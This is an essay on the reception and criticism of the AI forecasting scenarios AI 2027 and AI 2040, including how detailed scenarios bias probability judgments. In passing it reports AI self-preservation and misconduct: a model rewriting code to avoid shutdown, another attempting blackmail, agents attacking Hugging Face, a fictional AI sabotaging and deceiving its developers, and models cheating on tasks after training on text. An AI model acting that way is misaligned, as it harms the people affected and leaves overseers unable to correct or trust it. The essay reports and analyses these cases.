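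Other outlets were more careful with their headlines. The Week, for example, asked *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* Its article also quoted a Wall Street Journal column on tests in which one of OpenAI's models rewrote code to avoid being shut down and one of Anthropic's tried to blackmail an engineer. These were real experiments, and readers who saw them described alongside the scenario could easily take them as signs that its events had begun.

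*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) also overstates the claims of *AI 2027*. El Louadi writes that the scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". "Obsolete" is a reasonable word for people's place in the economy in both of the scenario's endings, but "almost certainly" is wrong for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Roose in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, which is alarming but well short of near certainty. That was also his personal estimate, not a claim in the scenario.

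The team knew that readers were missing how unsure it was about the early date for AGI. In its funding request, it considered adding an ending in which AGI arrives later to make this clear, and it put the chance of making new endings a priority at 25% to 50%. In November 2025, seven months after most of the coverage, it added a note on modal years to the scenario to address the same confusion.

### Reception in Chinese

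AI 2027 includes Chinese spies, a Chinese AI that betrays its own government and, in one ending, the fall of the Communist Party. People in mainland China could still open its website in April 2025 without a VPN. Chinese writers covered the scenario within a day of its publication, and many left out the parts about China.

The most prominent article came from the technology publisher New Intelligence Era (新智元). It appeared on the messaging platform WeChat, then on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a news outlet that works within the state's media rules. The headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article left out every event in the timeline involving China, including the theft of the American model, but kept the frightening parts, which suggests that its editors considered China's role more sensitive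 than the end of humanity. It also reported Kokotajlo's 70% estimate and Farhadi's criticism.

It is unclear whether the author made the cuts out of caution, an editor asked for them, or officials ordered them. Self-censorship is the simplest explanation, because the authorities had left the original site open. On the video site Bilibili, a 46-minute extract from the Patel interview stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. That may also have been censorship, but the uploader had taken the first four sections in order and may have wanted a short clip.

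Writers on smaller sites were bolder. A post on the programmers' site Juejin, whose title called the scenario a science fiction article, covered the theft and even Taiwan. It had 24 views two weeks later. The blogger Liu Wei described China's espionage and the betrayal by its AI, calling the country by a nickname, "East Big". But Liu told only the race ending, so readers of that post, like people who read only the BBC's summary, did not learn that the story could end differently.

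The largest audience that researchers found was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario had 155,480 views and more than 36 replies within days. Many replies objected to the portrayal of China as the villain. Some commenters suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy, while one took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. A few also cited Aschenbrenner, so *Situational Awareness* had some Chinese readers, though their number is unknown. Audiences elsewhere were tiny, and fewer writers had read the scenario than the number of articles implies. Several called it a 76-page document, which suggests they were copying one another.

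These details come mostly from the first four days after the launch, but a later account is consistent with them. Yundan Gong, who studies Chinese technology at King's College London, told the BBC that Chinese discussion had stayed mostly in informal forums and personal blogs, where people treated the scenario as semi-science fiction. Gong saw none of the debate or policy attention it had attracted in the United States. The political climate did not favour gloomy forecasts. In August 2025, China's government announced a plan for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027. According to *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in The New York Times, officials who promote AI as an economic engine may also be silencing pessimists, and censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. That would discourage a Chinese writer from promoting *AI 2027*, though some people did publish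 doomsday headlines about it in April.

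## What did critics object to, and how did the authors reply?

Some critics thought the claims in these documents were false. Others focused more on who gained from the claims, or feared that the documents would do harm even if the forecasts came true. Evidence about AI can show that a claim is false but not whether publishing it was wise, and an author's finances matter only for claims that readers have to take on trust. Lifland made a similar distinction in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), accepting some of titotal's corrections to the forecasting model but rejecting nearly all the arguments that such forecasts are not worth making.

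### Who gains from the stories?

The blogger SE Gyges argued in August 2025 that *AI 2027* makes the case OpenAI would put to its investors. By Gyges's figures, OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges argued that OpenAI cannot charge much more because competitors offer similar chatbots at similar prices, so investors will get their money back only if research soon yields something far more profitable. In the scenario, research does yield this for OpenBrain, which Gyges reads as OpenAI. The company stays ahead of every rival and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. In the slowdown ending, the President gives it the computing power of its American competitors.

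Gyges argued that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI but kept its view of the future, as people who leave a religion often keep most of its beliefs. Gyges thought the authors meant well and did not believe that Kokotajlo was deliberately promoting the company.

Kokotajlo disagreed with most of this but praised Gyges for reading the whole scenario carefully. A LessWrong user who answered Gyges point by point noted that the plot works equally well if OpenBrain is some other company. Gyges admitted misreading OpenBrain's 50% speed-up in early 2026 as a lead over competitors. The AI also kills the investors in one of the scenario's two endings, which would be odd in a sales pitch. Gyges does show that OpenAI would gain if the story's assumptions were true, which is a good reason to check them but not evidence that they are false.

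Aschenbrenner's interest is more direct, because his fund bet on the build-out he recommended, and some former colleagues saw his warnings as a pitch to investors. His defenders can answer that anyone who believed AGI was near would invest this way, and that people who bet on their own forecasts probably mean them. But an early investor also profits when other people come to agree with him, whether or not AGI arrives. This gives readers a reason to discount what he says on his own authority, such as his confidence that the laboratories would get round the shortage of training data, but not Epoch AI's figures on computing power, which they can look up.

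The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, extended the complaint to the whole industry in October 2026. He argued that AI companies set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists go along with it because they assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage of Coxon's thread, since nobody learns how governments or labour markets will respond by training a model. It is weaker as a history of the idea, because Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was speaking for an AI company. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also surveyed AI researchers, and 38% to 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes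 as bad as human extinction. Their answers do not make the estimate reliable, but a few companies' publicity is unlikely to explain them all.

### Attacks from the White House

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has attacked both the forecasts and the people behind them. In August 2025 he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that five large American companies were competing hard, so the fear that one model would dominate looked far-fetched, though he allowed that this could change. The objection applies to *AI 2027*, whose plot needs OpenBrain to pull ahead, and Max Harms had already raised it in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary on the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to Harms that most industries have a technological leader, and that an intelligence explosion would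 turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability. If they are right, close competition in 2025 is weak evidence about what happens once AI automates research.

Late in 2025 Kokotajlo moved his dates later. Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction" from the start, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry at having taken it seriously. When a reader asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions, he answered that the draft dated from December 2024, that a footnote on the site's front page gave later medians, and that he had told interviewers the same. This is a sound defense of his honesty, but a footnote does little to offset a year in the title, and Krishnan's irritation was foreseeable.

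Sacks's other attacks concern motive. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). After Coxon resigned, Sacks said that advocacy campaigns and media coverage were driving people's fears, according to *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (Rozen, 2026). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Coxon's colleagues did back him within hours, but they could equally have done so because they agreed with him as because they were part of a campaign.

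These criticisms don't address the documents' arguments, and the hosts of the All-In podcast, including Sacks, have agreed that AI poses a risk to human existence. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) made a similar charge in return, arguing that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also work to publicize AI risk. Both sides may be right about each other's funding, but that doesn't change the fact that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer.

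### Could the documents make things worse?

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that Aschenbrenner's short timelines could feed a race to AGI. A decade would give researchers time to improve safety methods and governments time to build trust, but if AGI is three years away, security officials can justify almost anything to get there first, from nationalising laboratories to shutting out foreign researchers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that talk of such a race also gives governments an excuse to ignore what existing AI does to their citizens. It argued that Washington, under both Biden and Trump, had pushed American companies ahead through public investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate.

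These objections concern what readers might do. Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen anyway, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to get safety right. One reader in the effective altruism movement objected to the text itself. Aschenbrenner describes AI research as fairly straightforward when he argues that AIs could take it over, yet he presents theft as China's main way to catch up. The reader argued that if the work is straightforward, China's many able researchers can do it too, and better security at American laboratories would not hold them back for long.

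*AI 2027* ends in catastrophe when its characters choose to race, and its authors wrote that they hoped none of it would happen. Gyges thought readers would instead conclude that being careful and beating China were much the same, because Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only American AI is ever safe. As evidence, Gyges cited Vice President Vance's reply to Douthat about pausing AI, which soon turned to China. Another LessWrong user found this uncharitable, because Washington had treated China as a rival for more than a decade and Vance had not ruled out a pause.

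Lifland's account of the writing gives Gyges some support. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write an ending in which humanity slows down for longer than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. The long international slowdown missing from *AI 2027* became the subject of *AI 2040*.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, wrote soon after the launch that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In a podcast conversation, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she said the forecasters had made the future look settled by advertising their credentials and telling a smooth story, and had put their hope that it would not happen in a footnote. Her example of a self-fulfilling prediction was venture capital, where investors hear that something will win and pour money into it,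 which helps it win. She also found nothing in the scenario that told readers what to do, since one committee vote decides between extinction and settling the galaxy. A friend of hers who works on AI safety came away discouraged.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team did not expect to influence events much. He said that policy proposals would follow, and that people would understand them better after seeing where things were heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than a few powerful people exerting influence behind the scenes. Huang answered that he probably underrated his influence and should have waited until the proposals were ready. She was right about the size of the audience, which Lifland put at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The proposals took another 15 months. But nobody has shown that the scenario made an intelligence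 explosion more likely. The team had also included a second ending, partly because a single ending might have made them look too sure of it.

Forecasts might also affect AIs directly, because models learn from text on the internet. Amodei worries that science fiction about rebellious machines could teach models to rebel, and he calls the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief". *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* collects such passages, using "hyperstition" to mean an idea that makes itself true.

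The AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. A model first learns to predict vast amounts of text, and its developers then train it to solve problems and behave as they want. The team thinks this later training shapes the model's values far more. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trains it to be, although fiction is full of murderous robots. The clearest evidence on the other side came from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave fake documents to two copies of Claude. One copy's documents said that it constantly cheats on its tasks, and the other's said that it never does. The first copy cheated more, but later training aimed at its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

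The team added that one more story would be a tiny fraction of a model's training data. They said that if such stories did turn out to matter, companies could filter them out or add stories about well-behaved AIs. Alexander's grant programme later gave $5,000 to Aaron Silverbook for about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well.

Newer evidence is less favorable to the team. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled study of the question, training fairly small models from scratch with different amounts of text about good and bad AIs. They concluded that such text changes how models behave, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. The argument that one scenario has little influence still holds, since no single document makes up much of the training text. The team did make an exception for a scenario that proved eerily accurate, because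 an AI might then identify itself as the AI in the story, which is how Gwern's Clippy goes wrong.

Critics on the left were more concerned with present harms. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly matters whether the executives are sincere. In Lennard's account, they began talking about extinction just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms, and the subject let them avoid harms that people already knew about.

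Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. AI researchers also hold both worries. More than half of those whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. So fear of extinction does not seem to reduce concern about other harms. But experiments on headline readers cannot settle Lennard's complaint about what executives choose to discuss or the AI Now Institute's about what governments neglect.

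### Will society change as fast as AI does?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case against the forecasts themselves, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute 12 days after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They argue that developing AI methods, building products on them, and getting people to use those products each take their own time. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little until owners rebuilt the plants around them, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, with more of their work consisting of directing and checking AI.

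Much of this criticism concerns the world outside the AI companies. *AI 2027* has an answer to this, because in its scenario AI speeds up research inside one company before most of the economy has changed. The policy writer Anton Leicht foresaw this answer and objected that investors will not keep paying for ever larger data centres unless AI products succeed. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for that long. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, was already valued at $30 billion. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15% to 17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computing used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the tariffs might cause a delay of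 a few months.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo debated each other on the podcast Bankless. They disagree most about whether AI research is itself one of the slow activities. It involves no patients and few regulators, but it needs experiments that run on scarce chips.

By November 2026 the normal-technology camp was addressing that question more directly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows. They call AI transformative but still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, because the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity.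 They accuse many AI company leaders of ignoring such bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose estimate for biology already allowed for several of them.

### Is superintelligence out of reach?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) denies that the companies can build superintelligence. He wrote on 10 September that nobody knows how to make it or whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that AIs will find the missing breakthroughs themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly trace the debate to 1990s science fiction. An old idea can still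 be right, so Newport's case depends on his claim about the missing breakthroughs.

Recent progress counts against Newport. OpenAI's researchers were already handing much of their work to AI agents when he wrote, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. None of this is superintelligence, and a proof is the kind of task with a checkable answer on which Kapoor and colleagues find AI strongest. More breakthroughs may be necessary, but AI is now helping to look for them, a process Newport called "a rhetorical crutch".

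Newport thinks the companies can do harm. He compares the OpenAI experiment behind the Hugging Face attack to sending experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" and wants someone to intervene. He and Amodei both want the companies to behave differently, but for very different reasons.

### Is *AI 2027* too mild?

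Some critics wanted a darker story. Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, called *AI 2027* a masterpiece but thought it did not go far enough. Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee lock its shared memory without a fight, when it knows how the researchers detect misalignment and could read their discussions on the company network. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, that trying to escape would have been very risky, and that the committee might have acted before it could react. But he conceded that the race ending already shows an AI talking its way out of trouble, so readers could take Dai's point as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

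Lifland shares some of that doubt. On AXRP he said that the people in the slowdown ending could not have been very confident of success, and that the team had probably put too few extraordinary events into the story. The team left out events such as a market crash and a war over Taiwan, each unlikely on its own, and knew that critics could mock any strange event it included. Lifland also thinks the race ending may be too dark in one respect. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources.

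## Do detailed scenarios mislead their readers?

A scenario has to follow one path through events, and readers tend to judge how likely that path is by how well its parts fit together. This is a poor guide, because an added detail can make a story more coherent but cannot make it more probable. People who apply this rule carelessly can make the opposite mistake and dismiss something likely.

### Why a fuller story can feel more likely

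People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge A and B together to be more likely than A alone. That cannot be true, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) cannot exceed 1. Each event a writer adds to a story therefore lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step, it is about 35%.

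People often judge a more detailed claim to be more probable, although adding a detail can never make a claim more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. People given the full description seem to have answered the easier question of how well each statement fitted it.

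One objection is that people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To rule this out, the researchers showed each person only one of the two statements, mixed in with others. Collins recounts in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that people still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller (1 being the most probable).

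The experiments closest to AI scenarios asked for forecasts. In 1982, some people estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, while others estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Students answered the first item in the table. People at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered the second. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

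| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Cause added | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

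The professionals rated the longer story about the Soviet Union more than three times as likely as its ending alone. A believable cause seems to produce much of the effect. In another test, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%.

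Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students rated a murder by an invented suspect as more likely when the statement added that he did it to stop an employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely and was not one people would think of on their own. *AI 2027* gives many explanations of this kind, such as why an AI trained to be honest might instead learn to lie well.

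The forecasting results can also be explained without assuming a reasoning error. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and people who had not thought of an invasion of Poland learned a reason to expect a diplomatic break. Readers of a scenario can learn in the same way, but they should then raise their overall estimate of the outcome to at least the probability they give the scenario's particular route to it. Someone persuaded by the account of Agent-4's sabotage has reason to worry more about AIs deceiving their makers, but hardly any more reason to expect the scenario's 6–4 committee vote over it.

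In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that futurists might spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and that readers might accept many unsupported claims because they are bundled around a few strong ones.

### Imagining an event, and believing in it

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Steven Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that the effect depends on how easily people can picture the event. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought themselves more likely to catch it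 than students who had only read about it, while those who struggled to picture symptoms such as an inflamed liver thought themselves less likely to.

The second result matters for AI because a scenario with named companies, a whistleblower and a White House meeting is easier to picture than an abstract warning about misaligned optimisation. Such a scenario may therefore correct a bias as well as create one. A reader who had dismissed AI takeover only because they couldn't picture it happening would be right to reconsider.

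These experiments took minutes and used single events, whereas *AI 2027* runs to 71 pages. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments on fears about AI used news headlines, which are shorter still. The British government's science office, GO-Science, commissioned research on how the public perceived the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, but people's opinions of a scenario don't show whether it changed their estimates. It is therefore uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to a long document with footnotes.

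In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to estimate the probabilities of several broad futures for a country, such as Canada, and then to work through detailed scenarios of how each could come about. Many raised their estimates for one future after another until the total passed 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen. The open-minded experts, who had usually forecast better than their more single-minded colleagues, were more susceptible to this because they could see how almost anything might happen and gave too much weight to each possibility.

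Detailed scenarios can mislead their writers too. The AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that writers who describe a future in painstaking detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they can imagine it more easily than the futures they have not written. It also warns of "illusory confidence", in which a writer grows surer of a story while still confused about the parts it glosses over.

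### When multiplying goes wrong

Anyone can make a prediction look absurd by cutting it into enough steps. Yudkowsky also named this error, calling it the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and suggested a 50% chance at each, which gives about 2%. Trump's win can't show by itself that 2% was wrong, but the method had a flaw that was visible beforehand, because a candidate who gets through the first few stages has shown unexpected strength, so the chances at the later ones should rise.

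The same applies to AI. Suppose a critic splits an AI takeover into ten steps, gives each an 80% chance, and multiplies them as if they were independent to get 11%. If fast technical progress drives most of the steps, they will tend to happen together. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 61%. Each step can still have an 80% chance when considered alone, so the critic may have judged every step correctly and still underestimated the chance of all ten by a factor of more than five.

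People also find it hard to give a step a probability of 97%, even when the earlier steps would make it nearly certain. A list of steps may leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. In *AI 2027* Chinese spies steal Agent-2, but a takeover could also happen if a Chinese company caught up by itself or an American AI escaped without any Chinese competition. Multiplying in the chance of the theft gives the probability of that particular story, which is a poor guide to the probability of a takeover. A fairer calculation uses steps broad enough to cover the alternatives and estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened.

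### The uneventful future is improbable too

*AI 2027* leaves out three shocks (a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, at 30% each). Both errors can arise from these same numbers. If the shocks are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

| What happens | Chance of each such story | Chance altogether |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Exactly one shock (three possible stories) | 14.7% | 44.1% |
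| Exactly two shocks (three possible stories) | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| All three shocks | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The single most likely story leaves out all three shocks, but it is wrong about 66% of the time. No other story has a probability above 14.7%. The reply by the LessWrong user Yitz, in which all three shocks happen, is the least likely of the eight. It was still useful because it described what a delay might look like, and some delay is more likely than none.

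The 66% figure assumes that the shocks are independent, but a war over Taiwan would probably cause a market crash. If the two always happened together, the chance of at least one shock would fall to 51%, and the case for expecting a delay would be much weaker. Scenario writers rarely have good evidence about such links, which is one reason to treat the 66% as an illustration.

The more shocks are possible, the less likely it is that none will happen. With 20 independent events at 10% each, the chance that none happens is 12%. In answering people who found *AI 2040* too full of unlikely events, thezvi wrote that a scenario without any is itself even more unlikely. This is true in the sense that something surprising will probably happen, but it doesn't make a story with two particular surprises likelier than a story with none. Readers are wrong to reject a scenario because its events are individually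 surprising, and writers are wrong to treat the likelihood of some surprise as support for the ones they chose.

A scenario's main claim can also be right when most of its details are wrong, so it helps to know which details the claim depends on. Nate Silver doubted that an AI could manipulate people as well as it does in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that their overall forecast would not change if it couldn't. They have to explain which details matter outside the story, because a narrative presents essential and incidental details in the same way.

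The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* shows how exact figures make the future look better understood than it is. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the dividend reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035. In *What Is AI 2040?*, the business consultant Hamamoto (2026), who checked the text in October, gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035. Alexander may have used an earlier version, or the two may adjust for prices differently. *AI 2040* itself describes the figures as uncertain and expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy and let governments share out a great deal of money.

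### What detail is good for

Scenario writers' best defence of detail is that it exposes gaps in a plan, a use they call scenario scrutiny. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. If the story keeps becoming implausible, the proposal probably has a problem.

The AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what a country that "beat China" to AGI would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI, try to have rival projects banned, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up. A detailed scenario has to specify which of these happens, while the slogan leaves it open. Plans to retrain displaced workers raise a similar problem. Workers moved to new jobs in earlier waves of automation, but a scenario in which AI can do all office work has to specify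 which jobs they would move to and how long those jobs would last before robots took them.

Writing *AI 2040* in detail also exposed a gap in the team's own plan that an abstract call for a verified treaty could have kept hidden. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also gave that work higher priority in the real world.

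Another test is whether every participant is acting on its own incentives. For instance, countries that would otherwise race will look for ways to break an agreement. One reader objected that the test makes no sense for a president like Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow no steady interest. A member of the team answered that the test is a check on plans, and that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if it gives reasons to expect it. Another reader pointed out that anyone writing a story also decides, often without saying so, who has the authority to stop a project and who can overrule them.

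Passing the test proves little. The team compares it to a construction bid, where it is reasonable to demand a blueprint but a blueprint alone does not win the contract. Stories are also a poor way to judge small measures. In the essay's example, OpenBrain is deciding whether to shut down Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. A law on AI companies' liability would do nothing at that point, but it might have prevented harmful products earlier. A story chosen to show one danger will make remedies for other dangers look useless.

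Detail also makes it possible to score a scenario. Jonny Spicer could grade Kokotajlo's 2021 story because it contained 35 checkable predictions, whereas a general warning that AI will disrupt society can never be clearly wrong. But scenario authors rarely state how confident they are in each event, so graders have to treat unlikely and near-certain events alike. Graders also learn little about the main claim from counting right and wrong details, unless somebody has worked out beforehand which details the claim depends on.

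### Is *AI 2040* too implausible to be useful?

*AI 2040* has faced stronger criticism than *AI 2027* for needing too much to go right. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". He later decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan, and called *AI 2040* the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction but didn't change his mind, and wanted more nimble plans.

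Their disagreement is about what the probabilities are for. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Hamamoto cites a supplement in which five authors' estimates range from 3% to 15% for Plan A, compared with 25–50% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland, who wrote the supplement, puts the chance of a great future at 42% if somebody attempts Plan A from early 2029. Multiplying 3–15% by 42% gives a 1–6% chance that the plan is adopted and leads to a great future. The chance that events follow the year-by-year story is lower still.

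That would come close to disqualifying a forecast. A recommendation should be judged more by what would happen if people followed it, and by whether they could. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 25% under the race. If those figures are roughly right, even a small increase in the chance of adoption is valuable. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing, sabotaging China or having one company spend its lead on safety. These estimates also come from people who favour the plan, and a critic who doubts them has no reason to accept the comparison.

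Alexander's introduction helps to show which steps readers should test. The authors stipulate that America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they naturally would, even when that thwarts America. The objection that no real president would be so wise therefore matters only if the plan is meant to be feasible. The authors do call it "plausible enough to aim for", so readers can reasonably question the American choices. China's acceptance of the deal and its later behaviour are predictions in either case.

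In *Selective Optimism*, a critique that thezvi discusses, Richard Ngo called the scenario an "optimistic forecast" and objected that readers cannot tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040, which he would make far slower. Readers cannot tell from the story whether the authors consider 2040 the best date or only the best one they thought possible. According to thezvi, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts, but it answers Ngo's objection only for people who read it.

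Other readers doubt that the future will be so tidy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, largely endorses the advice but expects the story to err towards a world that people can understand and relate to, as most science fiction does. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, complained that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this as the opposite of what the plan proposes.

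Some implausible details are useful because they prompt the right objections. In the story, China builds data centres in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy its own chips before the other seized them. Kyle Corbitt replied that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason was that Canada made a soft target. thezvi thought the economics could overcome voters' opposition. Nobody would have raised this objection to a general proposal for mutual deterrence, so the detail helped readers scrutinise the plan, as a scenario is supposed to.

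The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He attributed this to a gap between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Adding up the scenario's steps or rewriting them would not remove this more basic doubt, because it concerns a single premise.

### Limiting the harm

Multiple endings show readers uncertainty only about the points on which the endings differ. Both endings of *AI 2027* branch off after the intelligence explosion has begun, so they show that its outcome is uncertain but make its date look fixed. According to Hamamoto, the team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, uses 2030 as its default year partly so that the two scenarios cover different parts of the team's uncertainty about timing.

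Several separate scenarios can cover a wider range of futures, but readers can mistake the set for a full account of what is likely. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable and no large-scale misuse follows, though it said such futures are not unlikely. It wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and it considered misuse more important to policymakers. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* addresses this problem by telling readers that its five stories are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each.

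Stated probabilities would help more, but they fit badly into a narrative. The AI Futures Project gives the example of writing "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story. The team instead puts them in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* advises governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. Probabilities are most useful for the few events that the main claim depends on, with each one stated as the chance that the event happens if the earlier ones have.

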